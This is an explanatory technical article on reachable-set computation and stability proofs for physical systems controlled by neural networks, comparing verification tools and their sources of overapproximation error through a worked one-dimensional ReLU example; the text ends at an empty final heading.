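# Reachable sets and stability proofs for systems controlled by neural networks

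## What do reachability and stability each ask about a system controlled by a neural network?

A neural network control system is a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, controlled by a trained neural network. The network takes in measurements of the system's state and computes a control input, such as a steering angle, an acceleration or a thrust, which changes the state it measures next. Engineers train such controllers by reinforcement learning, or by imitation of a human or of a slower controller that plans by optimisation. The results often look good in simulation, but a simulation covers only the starting states tested. Formal verification aims for a mathematical proof that covers every starting state in a given set.

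Reachability analysis computes where the system can be during a limited time. Stability analysis, which goes back to a thesis that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov defended in 1892, concerns where the system settles when time has no limit. The two kinds of proof are easy to confuse because a plot of a computed reachable set shrinking towards a target looks much like a plot of convergence, and only the definitions make the difference clear.

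### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it by a differential equation

ẋ = f(x, u).

The state x is a list of n numbers (positions, speeds, angles), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the control input. The controller is a feedforward neural network, a function that a computer evaluates layer by layer. In the notation of Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, the input is y₀ = x and each layer computes

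yᵢ = μ(Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the layer's weights, the vector bᵢ its biases, and μ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. Common choices for μ are the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the hyperbolic tangent. The last layer often has no activation function. Once training is over the weights no longer change, so the controller is a fixed function u = N(x) without memory or chance. Plant and controller together form the closed loop.

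Real loops have a few more parts. In the loop described in *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), sensors measure the plant's state, a preprocessing step rescales or recombines the measurements, and the network maps the result to raw outputs. A postprocessing step then turns these outputs into an input that the actuators can deliver to the plant. In the paper's spacecraft-docking example, preprocessing divides the position coordinates by 1,000 and adds the current speed as an extra network input, while postprocessing applies a hyperbolic tangent that keeps the thrust between −1 and 1. Below, N stands for the whole chain from state to control input.

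### Sample-and-hold and continuous feedback

A digital controller reads the state at times 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, and holds its output constant between readings. This is called sample-and-hold, and Δ is the control period. Between the readings at iΔ and (i + 1)Δ, the plant follows ẋ = f(x, uᵢ) with the constant input uᵢ = N(x(iΔ)). In the model in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), computing the output can take any amount of time less than one period.

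Continuous feedback is the idealisation in which Δ shrinks to zero and the input follows the state at every instant, so the loop becomes a single differential equation, ẋ = f(x, N(x)). The two models can behave quite differently. For the plant ẋ = u with the controller u = −x, continuous feedback gives the state x₀e⁻ᵗ, which shrinks to zero. Under sample-and-hold, the state moves at the constant velocity −x₀ for a whole period and reaches (1 − Δ)x₀. It halves every period if Δ = 0.5, but if Δ = 3 it changes sign and doubles in magnitude every period.

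A proof for one model therefore does not apply to the other unless someone bounds the difference between them. Verification tools differ in which model they use. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 benchmark systems. The benchmarks come with control periods, such as 0.1 seconds for an adaptive cruise controller and 0.2 seconds for a simple model of a car. One of the tools, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so it treats each benchmark without the sample-and-hold.

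Faster sampling usually improves control because the controller acts on fresher data, but it makes verification harder because covering the same period takes more steps, and each step adds some approximation error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) analyzes the limiting case of continuous feedback for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Earlier work on the same system had assumed one control update per second.

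Sample-and-hold also means that x alone does not determine what happens next between readings, because the plant is still responding to an input that the controller computed earlier. Kochdumper and colleagues, whose method is for sampled loops, add the held input u to the state and set u̇ = 0 until the next reading. The definitions below avoid this complication by starting every trajectory at a sampling instant, or at any instant if the feedback is continuous.

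### Trajectories and reachable sets

A trajectory is the path of states that the closed loop follows from one initial state. We write φ(t, x₀) for the state at time t on the trajectory that starts at x₀. If f is locally Lipschitz (roughly, its slope stays bounded near each point), then x₀ and t determine φ(t, x₀) uniquely. Most nonlinear loops have no known formula for φ.

Uncertainty about the start turns the single state x₀ into an initial set X₀. The reachable set at time t contains the states that at least one trajectory from X₀ occupies at that time:

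R(t) = { φ(t, x₀) : x₀ ∈ X₀ }.

The reach tube over an interval is the union of these sets, as Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2018), in *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices*, define it:

R([t₁, t₂]) = the union of R(t) over all t with t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂.

For a cart that starts somewhere between 0 and 1 metres along a track and rolls at 1 metre per second, R(3) is the interval [3, 4], while R([0, 3]) is [0, 4]. The first interval is where the cart can be after three seconds, and the second is all the track that it may have touched by then. The length of time that an analysis covers, here three seconds, is its horizon. (If bounded disturbances also push the plant about, R(t) has to include the outcome of every possible disturbance; random ones need a treatment of their own.)

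The cruise-control benchmark is an example of a problem that can be solved with such sets. A lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and a following car between 10 and 11, each with a small range of possible speeds, and the lead car brakes. For the next 5 seconds, the specification requires the gap between the cars to be at least a safe distance of 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. States with a smaller gap are unsafe, and the specification holds exactly when the reach tube over those 5 seconds contains no unsafe states.

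Exact reachable sets are out of reach for general nonlinear systems. The question of whether a system can get from one given state to another is undecidable even for nonlinear difference equations, as Wang and colleagues point out, so no algorithm settles every case. Tools instead compute an overapproximation, a set R̂(t) that is guaranteed to contain the true one:

R(t) ⊆ R̂(t).

The extra states do not invalidate a proof of safety, because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the smaller one inside it. Likewise, if all of R̂(t) lies inside a goal region, every trajectory is in that region at time t. But the extra states can make the result inconclusive. Suppose a tool encloses the cart's true set [3, 4] in [2, 5] and there is an obstacle at 4.5. The cart cannot be at the obstacle at that moment, but the enclosure does not show this. For this reason, the method in *Chebyshev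 Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) returns only PROVEN or UNKNOWN. PROVEN is always right, while UNKNOWN can mean either that the system is unsafe or that it is safe but the enclosure is too loose to show it.

### Invariance, stability and attraction

The vocabulary of stability needs a target. The simplest is an equilibrium, a state x* at which the loop stays put, so that φ(t, x*) = x* for all t ≥ 0. Often a set is the better target, for example all states in which a car is inside its lane. The distance from a state to a set Λ is

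d(x, Λ) = the infimum of ‖x − z‖ over all z in Λ,

that is, the distance to the nearest point of the set. An equilibrium is the case in which Λ has a single member.

A set Λ is invariant if no trajectory leaves it:

x ∈ Λ implies φ(t, x) ∈ Λ for all t ≥ 0.

The definition concerns all future time, and it is silent about trajectories that begin outside the set. For those there are two further properties. The definitions of both for sets follow Lorenzetti and Weiss (2026), in *The strong stability of the Perron-Frobenius semigroup and almost global attractivity*. An invariant set Λ is Lyapunov stable if

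for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(x₀, Λ) < δ implies d(φ(t, x₀), Λ) < ε for all t ≥ 0.

A set is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a margin δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within δ of the set stays within ε of it forever. The definition does not require the trajectory to get any closer to the set.

Coming closer is the business of attractivity. A trajectory converges to Λ if

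d(φ(t, x₀), Λ) → 0 as t → ∞,

which means that for any tolerance there is a time after which the trajectory stays within it. That time may depend on x₀, and there need not be one deadline that serves for all starting states. The set Λ is attractive if every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it, and globally attractive if every trajectory does.

Asymptotic stability means Lyapunov stability and attractivity together, so a proof has to establish both. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) lists them as separate conditions for a network-controlled loop in discrete time. Proofs usually use a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that falls along every trajectory.

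The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which convergence happens:

A(Λ) = { x₀ : d(φ(t, x₀), Λ) → 0 as t → ∞ }.

Some texts, including *Geometrical theory of dynamical systems*, call the region of attraction the basin of attraction. Asymptotic stability is global when this region is the whole state space. A claim of asymptotic stability that omits the word "global" may hold only in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Lorenzetti and Weiss give the example ẋ = x³ − x, whose equilibrium at 0 is asymptotically stable with region of attraction (−1, 1). Solutions that start at 1 or −1 stay there, and those that start further out go to infinity in finite time. From x₀ = 2, this takes ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.14 time units.

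### Why attraction and stability are separate conditions

An equilibrium can be stable without attracting nearby trajectories, as in the frictionless oscillator ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁. Its trajectories are circles around the origin, so one that starts at distance 0.1 stays at distance 0.1 forever. Choosing δ = ε therefore satisfies the definition of stability for every ε > 0, but no trajectory converges to the origin except the one that starts there.

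Less intuitively, a set can attract every trajectory without being stable. Reversing the sign in the previous equation gives ẋ = x − x³, which Lorenzetti and Weiss also discuss. Its equilibria are −1, 0 and 1. Positive starts converge to 1, negative starts to −1, and a start at exactly 0 stays there, so the set {−1, 0, 1} attracts every trajectory. But the set is not Lyapunov stable, because a trajectory that starts just above 0 passes through 0.5 on its way to 1, and there it is 0.5 from the nearest member of the set. No margin δ therefore works for a tolerance of 0.4. Which properties hold depends on the target set. Without 0, the set {−1, 1} is Lyapunov stable but no longer attracts the trajectory that starts at 0. The whole interval [−1, 1] is both stable and globally attractive, but we learn less about where in the interval the system ends up.

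A single equilibrium can have the same defect on a circle, though not on a line, because a trajectory that moves away on a circle can go round and come back from the other side. Schlosser and Korda (2020), in *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming*, use the equation θ̇ = sin²θ for an angle θ. The angle never decreases, and every trajectory converges to one of the equilibria 0 and π, but a trajectory that starts just past either one travels half the circle to the other. Replacing sin²θ with sin²(θ/2) leaves only the equilibrium at 0. Every trajectory converges to it, but one that starts just past it goes all the way round the circle first.

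A controller that always brings a taxiing aircraft back to the centre line would satisfy attractivity, even if the aircraft sometimes ran onto the grass first. Lyapunov stability rules out large excursions after small deviations.

### A plant small enough to check by hand

The running example from here on has one state and one input:

ẋ = x + u.

Without control (u = 0) the state moves away from 0 at a rate proportional to its distance. The controller is a network with two hidden neurons and a gain k > 0:

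u = −k(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

In the layer notation above, the first layer has the weights 1 and −1, the output layer has the weights −k and k, and all biases are zero. When x is positive the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0. When x is negative the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which the subtraction turns back into x. Either way the bracket equals x, and the network computes u = −kx exactly. Under continuous feedback the closed loop is therefore

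ẋ = (1 − k)x,

a linear equation whose behaviour anyone can check by hand. The controller is nevertheless a genuine ReLU network with a kink in each neuron, and a verification tool has to handle it as one.

### The two questions side by side

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) contrast reachability and stability in terms of "some" and "all". Reachability analysis computes the states that some trajectory visits, usually over a finite horizon. Stability analysis has to show that all trajectories settle in the target set, with no time limit. Xie and Alanwar, however, describe reachability as the question of whether all trajectories from a set meet a specification. Both descriptions are correct, because a set that holds every state visited by some trajectory is what one needs to prove a claim about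 all of them. The remaining difference between reachability and stability is how they treat time.

Reachability analysis computes the set of states the system can reach within T seconds, R([0, T]), or an enclosure of that set, for a T chosen beforehand.

Stability concerns where every trajectory ends up. Answering this requires a set Λ and a proof that d(φ(t, x₀), Λ) → 0 as t → ∞ for every x₀ in X₀. Asymptotic stability also requires that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of Λ stays within ε of it at every future time.

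## How do the tools compute a reachable set?

Most tools for sampled loops repeat the same four steps once per control period. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, write the procedure out as an algorithm, and Wang and colleagues use it as a common framework for comparing tools. It begins with X̂₀ = X₀ and then, for each period i = 0, 1, …, K − 1, runs as follows:

1. Take X̂ᵢ, a set that contains every state the loop can occupy at time iΔ.
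2. Compute a set Uᵢ that contains the network's output N(x) for every x in X̂ᵢ.
3. Enclose every solution of ẋ = f(x, u) that starts in X̂ᵢ and has a constant input u from Uᵢ, for the whole period from iΔ to (i + 1)Δ. Add this piece, called a flowpipe, to the reach tube.
4. Evaluate the flowpipe at its end time. The result is X̂ᵢ₊₁.

After K periods, the flowpipes cover the horizon KΔ. We can show by induction that their union is an overapproximation. If X̂ᵢ contains all the true states at time iΔ, then Uᵢ contains all the true inputs, so the flowpipe contains all the true trajectories and X̂ᵢ₊₁ contains all the true states at the next reading.

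The argument holds as long as steps 2 and 3 each return an enclosure, so developers can pair any method that bounds a network's outputs with any method that encloses solutions of differential equations. Both kinds of method existed before anyone combined them, but the combination turned out to be much weaker than either method alone. Most differences between tools come from attempts to fix this weakness.

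### Enclosing the plant

For a nonlinear plant, step 3 usually relies on Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function g on a domain D is a polynomial p together with an interval I, the remainder, such that

g(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The polynomial follows the shape of the function and the remainder covers whatever the polynomial misses. Flow\*, a tool for differential equations that several of the programs below use, builds its flowpipes this way. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe the construction. It starts from the integral form of the equation,

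x(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(x(s), u) ds,

which turns a rough guess for the solution into a better one. For the running example ẋ = x + u with u held constant, the guess x₀ gives x₀ + (x₀ + u)τ, and feeding that in again gives x₀ + (x₀ + u)(τ + τ²/2). The tool stops at some chosen degree and proposes a remainder I₀. It then puts the polynomial plus I₀ through the integral once more. If the new remainder lies inside I₀, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise the tool enlarges I₀ and tries again.

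In the example, the new remainder is (x₀ + u)τ³/6 + τI₀. With a period of 0.1 seconds, |x₀| ≤ 0.1 and |u| ≤ 0.15, a proposal of ±0.00005 passes the test because the new remainder is at most about ±0.000047, so the plant step adds almost no error here.

### Two tight steps and a loose result

In the running example with gain k = 1.5, the closed loop under continuous feedback is ẋ = −0.5x, so an initial set of radius 0.1 around zero shrinks to radius 0.1e⁻¹, about 0.037, in 2 seconds.

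Now run the four steps with a period of 0.1 seconds. For x between −0.1 and 0.1, each of the two neurons outputs something between 0 and 0.1, so interval arithmetic puts u = −1.5(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) between −0.15 and 0.15. That is exactly the range of the controller. The plant with u held has the solution

x(0.1) = e^0.1 x₀ + (e^0.1 − 1)u ≈ 1.105x₀ + 0.105u,

whose largest value over the two ranges is about 0.126. The true radius after one period is 0.095. Neither step made an error, yet the computed set is a third too large.

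The value 0.126 comes from pairing x₀ = 0.1 with u = +0.15, but the controller outputs −0.15 at that state. The set Uᵢ contains the inputs that occur but does not record which state produces each one, so the plant step must include pairings in which the input pushes the state in the wrong direction. The computed radius grows by a factor of 1.263 per period and reaches 10.7 after 2 seconds, when the true radius is 0.034.

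Continuous feedback gives the cleaner formula. If r is the computed radius and u can be anything in [−1.5r, 1.5r] regardless of x, then

ṙ = r + 1.5r = 2.5r,

and r reaches 0.1e⁵ ≈ 14.8 after 2 seconds, about 400 times the truth. For a general gain the computed growth rate is 1 + k where the true one is 1 − k. A stronger controller therefore makes the real set shrink faster and the computed set grow faster.

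The same failure occurs in realistic systems. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tried the plain combination on a benchmark called TORA, in which a rotating weight has to bring a cart on a spring to rest. The controller had 300 neurons and a period of one time unit. When only output ranges were passed from the network to the plant, the computation broke down after 2 control steps. A method that kept a formula for u in terms of x completed all 20.

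### Polynomials in place of the network

That method, implemented in the tool Sherlock, dates from 2019 and was one of the first repairs. In each period, Sherlock samples the network's inputs and outputs over the current set and fits a polynomial p to them by regression. The polynomial only approximates the network, so Sherlock also bounds the error. It first replaces the polynomial with a piecewise linear function and bounds the difference between the two. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method that can handle such functions, can then bound the largest gap between the piecewise linear function and the network, with help from local gradient search. The two bounds together form the remainder I of a Taylor model, u ∈ p(x) + I, which Flow\* can carry through the plant while preserving the dependence of u on x.

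Huang and colleagues published ReachNN the same year to cover other activation functions. It uses Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of a function's values on a regular grid. In one variable, on the interval [a, b], the Bernstein polynomial of order m for a function g is

p(x) = Σᵢ g(a + i(b − a)/m) · C(m, i) · sⁱ(1 − s)^(m−i), with s = (x − a)/(b − a) and i from 0 to m.

The formula uses only values of g, so it works even where g has a kink. To bound the remainder, ReachNN measures the error at sample points and adds a margin to cover the points between them. The margin is computed from a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the function can change.

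Both methods treat the network as a single function of its inputs. This takes a lot of computation, because a grid with 10 points per axis has 10,000 points for 4 inputs and a million for 6. Wang and colleagues say the approach is practical only up to a few dimensions. A successor, ReachNN\*, sped it up with parallel computation, according to the survey of earlier tools in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023).

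### The network as a hybrid system

Verisig, also from 2019, avoided approximating the network by translating it into something that plant tools already handled. The sigmoid σ is the solution of a quadratic differential equation. For a fixed input z, the function g(s) = σ(sz) satisfies

dg/ds = z g(1 − g), g(0) = ½,

and at s = 1 it equals σ(z). Evaluating a neuron thus becomes following a differential equation for one unit of artificial time. The whole network becomes a hybrid system, one that switches between several sets of differential equations, and Flow\* can analyse it together with the plant.

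The translation is exact, but Huang and colleagues point out that the resulting model can be prohibitively large and that the method works only for sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activations. ReLU has no such equation. In 2021, Verisig 2.0 replaced the translation with Taylor models passed through the network.

### Pushing sets through the layers

A cheaper approach pushes a set through the network one layer at a time. Because every layer begins with a linear map, the tool needs a kind of set on which linear maps are easy. The most common is the zonotope,

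{ c + Σⱼ βⱼgⱼ : −1 ≤ βⱼ ≤ 1 },

with a centre c and vectors gⱼ called generators. A linear map sends a zonotope to a zonotope exactly, by acting on c and each gⱼ. An activation function does not, so the tool replaces it by a line plus an error and adds a new generator for the error.

For a ReLU whose input x lies between −r and r, the best such line has slope ½: ReLU(x) = x/2 + e, with e between 0 and r/2. The second neuron of the running example gives ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + e′ with the same bounds on e′. Their difference is x + (e − e′), so

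u = −1.5x ± 0.75r.

The terms e and e′ are always equal (both are |x|/2) and cancel, but the tool assigns them separate generators, so the cancellation is lost in its calculation. The computed radius now obeys ṙ = (1 − 1.5 + 0.75)r = 0.25r, so it still grows, but only to 0.165 after 2 seconds.

Some tools use richer sets. NNV works with star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow any linear inequalities on the coefficients, and with several other shapes. For linear plants it can compute exact reachable sets, as Zhang and colleagues note. JuliaReach pushes zonotopes through the network and Taylor models through the plant. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both. Xie and Alanwar define these as

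{ c + Σᵢ (Πₗ αₗ^Eₗᵢ) Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼgⱼ : −1 ≤ αₗ, βⱼ ≤ 1 },

where the exponents Eₗᵢ are whole numbers. The factors αₗ can appear in several terms at once, so the set can be curved and can record that two coordinates move together. Sums, products and all other polynomial operations on such sets are exact. A sigmoid still needs an approximation, because no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the sigmoid's graph over an interval. Each step also adds terms, and the tool has to merge some of them to keep the set manageable, at the price of further extra states.

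Wang and colleagues class NNV, JuliaReach and CORA as range methods because their sets describe where the states are without expressing each state as a function of the initial one. The label can mislead for CORA, whose shared factors preserve some of the dependence. The runaway growth described above depends on whether the tool keeps the same symbols when it goes from network to plant and back. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) presents a method designed to keep them. It describes every block of the loop by linear expressions in shared symbols, which preserves linear dependencies from block to block, and then extends the expressions to polynomials.

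### Taylor models and linear bounds

POLAR-Express combines the layer-by-layer approach with Taylor models whose variables are the initial states. At every layer and in every period, the polynomial part still describes how the current value depends on the initial state. Wang and colleagues call this a functional overapproximation. It takes more computation than computing only a range, since polynomials in many variables have many terms, but it handles larger initial sets and longer horizons.

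For each ReLU whose input can have either sign, POLAR-Express uses a Bernstein polynomial p. Because ReLU is convex, p never lies below it, and on an interval containing 0 the gap is largest at 0, where it equals p(0). Lowering p by half of p(0) leaves an error of at most p(0)/2 in either direction. In the running example with order 2, p(x) = (x + r)²/(4r) and p(0) = r/4. When the output layer subtracts the second neuron from the first, the squares cancel and leave x, so

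u = −1.5x ± 0.375r.

The computed growth rate is now 1 − 1.5 + 0.375 = −0.125, which is negative. The table compares the calculations under continuous feedback.

| What the calculation knows about u | Growth rate of the radius | Radius after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| u = −1.5x (the truth) | −0.5 | 0.037 |
| −1.5x ± 0.375r (order-2 polynomials) | −0.125 | 0.078 |
| −1.5x ± 0.75r (lines of slope ½) | 0.25 | 0.165 |
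| anywhere in [−1.5r, 1.5r] | 2.5 | 14.8 |

A more accurate approximation of one neuron can give a worse result for the layer. Wang and colleagues approximate a sigmoid by two cubic polynomials, one with a remainder of at most 0.00019 and the other with a remainder of at most 0.00024. After substituting a Taylor model for the input, the first gives a remainder of about 0.048 and the second about 0.025. POLAR-Express therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for smooth activations and chooses between them after the substitution.

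Linear bounds are coarser than polynomials but much faster on large networks. The standard method, CROWN, comes from research on image classifiers. For a ReLU with input z between l < 0 and h > 0 it uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), with any α between 0 and 1.

Starting from the network's output, CROWN substitutes these bounds backwards layer by layer until only the input x is left:

W̲x + b̲ ≤ N(x) ≤ W̄x + b̄.

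CROWN works backwards from the network's output, so it can choose each neuron's upper or lower bounding line according to that neuron's effect on the output. CROWN-Reach combines these bounds with Flow\*'s Taylor models for the plant. It also splits the initial set and processes the pieces in parallel.

In May 2026 Shen and Chou published DiffReach, which restricts Taylor models to the fixed-size form c + Az + I, optionally with a few quadratic terms, so that a graphics processor can handle many at once. DiffReach gives CROWN's upper and lower bounds the same slope, W̲ = W̄, so the network's output is itself a linear Taylor model and goes straight into the plant step. The computation is differentiable, so Shen and Chou can train controllers with a penalty on wide tubes, using the derivative of the tube's size with respect to the network's weights.

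They present the direct connection as an advance over POLAR and CROWN-Reach, which they say typically pass only intervals between the two parts. In their summary in the competition report by Sasaki and colleagues, the CROWN-Reach developers say their tool combines the Taylor models and linear bounds symbolically. Both descriptions can be right. Standard CROWN accepts only a box as input, so a Taylor model may lose its dependencies when it enters the network, even if the tool combines it with the linear bounds at the output.

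### Wrapping

Even a tool that keeps track of how the control depends on the state accumulates error if it stores sets in a shape that does not fit them. The frictionless oscillator of the previous section, ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁, only rotates its initial set. Suppose that set is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the tool stores only boxes aligned the same way. After an eighth of a turn the true set is a tilted square, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. If the tool continues from that box and draws a new one every eighth of a turn, then after a full turn the true set is back where it began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

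Shorter steps make this growth worse. A step through a small angle θ multiplies the width by cos θ + sin θ, or roughly 1 + θ. As the steps shrink, the growth over a full turn approaches a factor of e^(2π), about 535. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, and they knew about it long before neural networks were used as controllers.

Wrapping adds less error to Taylor models because their polynomial part can tilt and bend with the set. But the remainder is a box, so wrapping still enlarges it. To reduce this, POLAR-Express keeps remainders symbolic for as long as it can. Given linear maps A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ, it stores the original box and the product Aₘ⋯A₁, and computes a new box once at the end rather than after each map. For the oscillator, the product of eight eighth-turns is the identity, so the result is the original square.

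### Embedding systems

immrax skips the separate network step and turns the whole closed loop into a larger differential equation for the corners of a box. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) gives the theory. If x̲ and x̄ are the lower and upper corners, the embedding system is

d/dt x̲ = d(x̲, x̄), d/dt x̄ = d(x̄, x̲),

where the function d, called a decomposition function, bounds the plant's rate of change over the box. A single trajectory of this system, which has twice as many dimensions as the original, encloses all trajectories that start in the initial box.

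This method works because a trajectory can leave a box only through a face, so the upper limit of x₁ has to rise only as fast as x₁ can rise on the face x₁ = x̄₁. In the running example, the upper face is the single point x = r, where the controller outputs −1.5r. Bounding the network only at that point gives the true rate, ṙ = −0.5r, while bounding it over the whole box gives ṙ = 2.5r again. In higher dimensions a face contains many states, and *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) builds the closed-loop embedding from CROWN's linear bounds on the network. Evaluating the controller on the face is valid only under continuous feedback, which immrax assumes.

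The toolbox paper, *immrax* (2024), automates the construction. Given a system and a way to bound its equations (operation by operation, or through their derivatives), the software returns the embedding system. Following one trajectory is fast, and many boxes can run side by side on a graphics processor. But boxes wrap. Shen and Chou compared DiffReach with immrax's interval method on a quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter. immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger and in up to 95% of runs overflowed to infinite volume. Its developers have since added a second algorithm, which Sasaki and colleagues describe. It replaces the box by a polytope, a set bounded by flat faces, and builds the embedding from a linearisation around one central trajectory. (Embedding systems can also have equilibria, and these bear on infinite time, as a later section explains.)

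### Balls around one trajectory

LRT-NG, a 2020 tool by Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, follows a single trajectory and draws a ball around it that is large enough for all the others. To find the radius it needs the sensitivity F(t, x) = ∂φ(t, x)/∂x, the matrix that says how a small change in the start changes the state at time t. For a closed loop ẋ = f(x) it satisfies

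dF/dt = (∂f/∂x) F, with F equal to the identity at t = 0.

LRT-NG computes one enclosure of F that holds for all initial states. The largest norm F can have within this enclosure is the stretching factor Λ, so an initial ball of radius δ₀ ends up inside a ball of radius Λδ₀. For ẋ = −0.5x, F is e^(−0.5t) and Λ is 0.368 after 2 seconds. An initial radius of 0.1 therefore shrinks to 0.037, which is the true radius. The method preserves the control's dependence on the state because F is the derivative of the whole closed loop.

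An ellipsoid often fits the true set better than a ball. LRT-NG uses a formula to find the ellipsoid of least volume under the linearised motion and intersects it with an ordinary ball. It also moves the centre as a single point and adds the resulting numerical error to the radius, so it doesn't need to put a box around the centre at every step.

The theory assumes that f is at least twice differentiable, so it doesn't cover ReLU controllers. Gruenbacher and colleagues tested LRT-NG on a cart balancing a pole, with controllers that are themselves differential equations. From an initial set of radius 0.0001, LRT-NG computed reachable sets up to 1 second with one controller and 0.57 seconds with another. Flow\* and CAPD, an established library for rigorous integration, could not compute them beyond 0.135 seconds with the first controller. GoTube, a related tool, offers statistical guarantees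 and belongs with the methods for random systems.

### Splitting the initial set

All these approximations are more accurate on smaller sets, so the simplest way to reduce their error is to split the initial set into pieces, analyse each and take the union of the results. In the running example, splitting at zero is enough. On [0, 0.1] the first neuron's input is never negative and the second's is never positive, so both neurons are linear there. The slope-½ approximation is then unnecessary, u = −1.5x holds exactly, and the union of the two results has the true radius.

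Splitting helps much less when the calculation has discarded how u depends on x. If u is bounded independently of x within each piece, the pieces still grow at the rate 2.5 while their centres move towards zero. It takes 235 pieces to bring the radius of their union at 2 seconds back down to 0.1. Splitting as finely along two axes would take more than 55,000 pieces.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues combined the two remedies for linear plants in discrete time in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021). They used linear bounds on the network, so that the analysis no longer applied the extreme controls at every state, and then partitioned the initial set. The combination was five times less conservative than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a slower but tighter kind of optimisation, and took 1/150 of the time.

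Graphics processors have further reduced the time splitting takes. In Shen and Chou's tests, splitting into 8 pieces cut the average volume from 91.9 to 27.6, while the runtime rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gain depends on the system. For a robot arm with 10 joints, the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip was 0.84 without splitting and 0.74 with 512 pieces, while 100,000 simulated trajectories covered 0.48. A controller's training also affects how much splitting it needs. On the competition's navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, which required recursive splitting, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained for robustness.

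Some splitting is necessary only because of the type of polynomial used. Xie and Alanwar point out that a Taylor series is accurate near its centre but may not converge across a wide set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the true range. Higher degrees are worse, because the function has singularities at ±0.2i and the series converges only within 0.2 of its centre. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which is fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Taylor series have the same problem with sigmoids that switch sharply between two control modes, near the switching point. Xie and Alanwar proved that for such functions no Taylor degree works beyond a certain width, while the width a Chebyshev polynomial can cover grows in proportion to its degree. Their results are for discrete-time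 maps, and extending them to a continuous-time plant requires a separate bound on the integration error.

### Analysing many steps at once

Each time the tool returns to step 1, it must describe the current states with some fixed kind of set, which introduces much of the excess. One-shot analysis avoids this by treating several steps as one large function. For a discrete-time loop x(t + 1) = F(x(t)) in which the plant model is also a network, T steps form a single network T times as deep. A verifier can bound that network's output directly from the initial set, without storing any set for the times in between.

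One-shot analysis should give tighter bounds than step-by-step analysis. In *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) proved that its bounds are at least as tight for a large class of verifiers, those that can be written as an optimisation problem with separate constraints for each layer. This class includes CROWN's backward substitution. The result holds because any point that satisfies the constraints of the one-shot problem also satisfies those of the step-by-step problem. Forward propagation of linear bounds falls outside the class, and Chen and colleagues found a two-dimensional oscillator on which its one-shot bounds are looser than its step-by-step ones.

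On a cart-pole system, the step-by-step boxes became too large to be useful within 8 steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30. But computing 8 steps took 161.3 seconds in one shot and only 3.1 seconds step by step. Chen and colleagues recommend combining as many steps as time and memory permit. Storing the intermediate sets with more faces also brings the step-by-step boxes closer in size to the one-shot boxes.

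Zhang and colleagues' tool DeepNNC likewise computes the reachable set at each later time directly from the initial set, so errors at one time do not carry over to the next, but it treats the loop as a black box that it can only simulate. For each coordinate, it searches the initial set for the smallest and largest value at time t. A Lipschitz constant of the loop limits how far the true extreme can lie beyond the values already found, so the search can stop once the remaining uncertainty is below a tolerance. The method works with any Lipschitz activation function, but its guarantee holds only if the constant is large enough. The bound that Zhang and colleagues derive for the constant grows exponentially with time, so in practice DeepNNC estimates local constants, and an estimate that is too small could make it miss reachable states. The search is also nested, with one level for each uncertain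 coordinate of the initial state, so computation time rises steeply with dimension.

### Which tools are current

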